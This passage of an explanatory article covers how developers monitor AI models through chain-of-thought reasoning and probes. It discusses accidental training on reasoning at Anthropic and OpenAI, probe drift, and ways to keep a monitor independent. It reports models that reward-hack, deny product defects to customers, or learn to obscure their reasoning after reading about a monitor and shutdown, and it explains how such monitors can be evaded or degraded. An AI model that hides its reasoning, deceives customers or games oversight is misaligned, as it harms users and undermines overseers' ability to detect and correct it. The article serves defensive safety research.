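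Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways such training can work. In revelation, the model behaves as before, but its reasoning now shows what it is doing. In replacement, it switches to different reasoning and different behaviour. Most of the improvement in correct programs came from replacement, with the model producing more of the kind of reasoning that had already led to correct code before the repair. The share of hacks caught also rose, which is consistent with some revelation as well.

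A second experiment used a customer-support model, based on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, that had learned to deny product defects. The training reduced denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of conversations about defective products, and the share of denials that the monitor detected rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. The researchers have not yet established whether such gains last after further training or when a model adapts to avoid monitoring.

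### Exposures at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies try to keep the chain of thought out of the reward, and both disclosed in 2026 that they had sometimes failed. In its April risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that a technical error had given the code that computes rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved office tasks, the use of graphical interfaces and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

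Anthropic does not know how much this changed the model's reasoning, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its thoughts down. When researchers replaced the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, its performance did not drop. This suggests that the wording did not carry a hidden code, at least in maths, but the test cannot detect thoughts that the model left out.

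Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that this was not the first such error. An earlier one exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training, and Opus 4 was affected because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid the practice. Redwood, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours by reading 100 random inputs to the reward function. If 8% of inputs contain reasoning text, the chance of finding none in 100 random inputs is about one in 4,000. At 0.01%, the same audit would find the problem at most 1% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it would require reading about 30,000 inputs.

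Redwood's critique also praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI then built an automatic scanner and used it to check past training runs. It found that graders had received the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and some Instant and mini models. OpenAI's analyses showed no clear loss of monitorability, meaning how much a monitor can learn from the reasoning.

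Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with that conclusion. OpenAI had found that giving graders access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and that a general measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant. It also repeated GPT-5.4 Instant's training without the error and got the same result. The reviewer concluded that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident had raised.

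The remaining concern is rare effects. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned wanting power for itself in 0.1% of those, or 15 in every million runs overall, and the grader lowered the model's reward only then, the model could learn to stop mentioning such goals while its reasoning on every other subject stayed the same. A general measure would not change. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% probability that something like this happened.

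OpenAI ran experiments that put pressure on the reasoning, and the properties it measured did not change. The pressure nearly always affected more samples than it had in the released models. But different properties may respond at different speeds, and the experiments did not target rare admissions. Training runs at this scale are also so large that a tiny fraction of one may be larger than most published experiments.

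### The dispute over using monitors in training

These incidents were accidents, but some researchers argued in 2026 that developers should sometimes train on monitors deliberately. They point out that developers already do this with outputs, since a judge who rates answers is a kind of monitor. On this view, developers have to decide which signals to use for training and which to keep for measurement.

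They mainly argue that several different signals are harder to fool than one. A shortcut that escapes a probe may still appear in the chain of thought, and one that escapes both may fail a held-back test. If misbehaviour that fools every signal is hard to learn, honest work may be the easiest way to earn the reward. They add that developers have more careful responses to a detection than subtracting points, such as repairing the faulty task that made the shortcut possible, leaving the run out of training, or working out which principle the model broke and teaching it that principle.

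The effect on monitorability may also depend on whether rewards for the chain of thought conflict with the reward for the output. According to *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict* (Kaufmann et al.), rewards for the chain of thought do not reduce monitorability when they agree with the output reward or are unrelated to it. For example, a penalty for mentioning reward hacking conflicts with a test score that hacking improves, while a reward for clear grammar may not conflict with anything.

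The older, opposing view is that developers should train only on a model's final output. Zvi Mowshowitz argued for this in a 2025 essay, which called training on the monitoring signal *The Most Forbidden Technique*. He argued that developers discover misbehaviour by inspecting how the model reached its output, and that training on the inspection techniques teaches the model to defeat them. Critics of the 2026 proposals add that commercial incentives make a limited exception hard to maintain. A company might train on the reasoning to fix ordinary faults such as sloppy answers, and lose the evidence it would need if a later model were deliberately deceiving it.

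The critics also question whether the signals are diverse enough. If two monitors miss the same 2% of shortcuts, training against both will concentrate the remaining misbehaviour in that 2%. This overlap is hard to measure in advance, and training may enlarge it. One commenter proposed an experiment that would help. Researchers would take a model with a known fault and several methods of detecting it, train against one method, and measure both how much the fault declines and how much worse the other methods become at finding what remains.

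The existing experiments support neither side fully. Frozen probes and penalties on reasoning text failed in the way Mowshowitz predicted, while continuously updated probes improved honesty and left the monitored property detectable. But the successful studies used fairly small models and short training runs. The Zurich and Tübingen researchers leave open whether updating the probes would still work under stronger optimisation, so developers of frontier models cannot yet rely on it.

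Both sides value held-out monitors. They disagree mainly about how independent of the training signals these monitors need to be. Supporters of training on monitors would accept a final check that resembles those signals if it let them remove much more misbehaviour. Critics consider an independent check indispensable, because without one nobody could tell whether training had removed the misbehaviour or hidden it.

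### Changes without a monitor in the reward

A monitor can also stop working when nobody has trained against it. Ordinary training changes how a network represents things, so a probe's direction may no longer match the property it once measured. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tracked this in a seven-billion-parameter model that its developers were training to write code. The probe identified which task in a prompt belonged to which name. Its accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 when it was left unchanged. Refitting it at each stage limited the fall to 0.792, recovering about half of the loss.

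The drift can be much worse. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fitted to a model still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps in all six pairs tested. Fitting a map between the old and new activations could restore the probes' performance, though a simple rotation recovered only about half of the loss.

A probe can become unreliable even when the model's weights stay the same. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) studied methods that adapt a model by adding learned material to its input. Probes trained on the original activations scored between 0.77 and 0.83 on those activations, but between 0.16 and 0.73 after adaptation. Padding of the same length lowered scores similarly, so much of the drop may come from the longer input rather than from what was learned. Developers should therefore also retest the probe after rewriting a long system prompt. Ravulapalli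 and Chadha cite a 2026 study by Duan in which fine-tuning made old probes unreliable but lowering the precision of a model's weights did not.

The chain of thought can deteriorate in similar ways. Anwar and colleagues rewarded GPT-OSS-120B for short reasoning, which lowers running costs. After 200 steps, its average monitorability on science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale. Other researchers have found that rewarding only the final output can make the reasoning less revealing, perhaps because a model that learns to write harmless-looking answers also learns to write harmless-looking reasoning. The customer-support model was not rewarded for obscuring its reasoning, but learned to do so from documents that described a monitor and the threat of being shut down.

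A model can also inherit the effects of earlier models' training. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from even earlier ones. Some of the oldest had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Even if a company never rewards a new model's reasoning, the model may pick up habits from earlier models whose reasoning was rewarded.

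### Keeping a monitor independent

The most important rule is to keep at least one monitor out of training and selection. It should be a different kind of monitor from those used in training, because a second probe trained on the same data as the first is likely to fail in the same places. For example, the developer of a coding agent might train it using the visible tests and a model that reviews the code, and use the chain of thought, a probe and a private set of tests only for measurement.

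Deciding what to do when a held-out monitor finds a problem is harder. If the developer changes the training until the monitor stops flagging the problem, the monitor has become a training signal that a person applies. Anthropic describes a procedure that uses three separate sets of data. The first comes from monitoring and audits, and nobody adjusts the training against it directly. When it reveals a problem, staff build a small fixed test that reproduces the problem and use that test to compare possible remedies. The training data for the remedy comes from a third source that differs from both. Anthropic also tries to find the cause first, and has left some problems alone because it did not understand them well enough. Monitoring and audits still influence training indirectly, so the procedure reduces the optimisation pressure on them without eliminating it.

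Developers should also record every exposure, including the monitor, the model and its predecessors, the number of runs, the stage of training, and whether the score affected a reward, a data filter or a choice between models. Data filters are easy to forget, and Anthropic's report lists one that had access to reasoning text as an exception to its own rule. To find accidental exposures, Redwood suggests changing only the reasoning in randomly chosen runs and checking whether the reward changes by more than its normal variation. Since Anthropic's large error was confined to a few kinds of task, testing a few runs from every training environment would find such errors sooner than sampling at random from all runs.

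After each training run, the developer should measure the monitor's detection rate and false alarm rate again on new runs by the new model, using labels that do not come from the monitor. For reasoning text, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides code and most of the datasets that OpenAI uses for this purpose. Public tests can end up in training data, so Anthropic filters out the tests it uses by searching for marker strings that their creators put in them. For a probe, the developer should test both the old version and one refitted on fresh examples. If the old probe flags fewer runs than before, the other measurements help explain why.

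| Refitted probe | Held-back tests | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Flags fewer runs | Find fewer shortcuts | The agent's behaviour has improved |
| Flags as many runs as before | Find as many shortcuts | The old probe has drifted, or training has taught the model to avoid it |
| Flags fewer runs | Find as many shortcuts | Neither probe can now read the behaviour reliably |

In the second case, the developer can replace the old probe and check the record of exposures to see whether training pressure could be responsible. In the third, refitting has not helped, so the developer has to rely on other signals until a probe passes the tests again.
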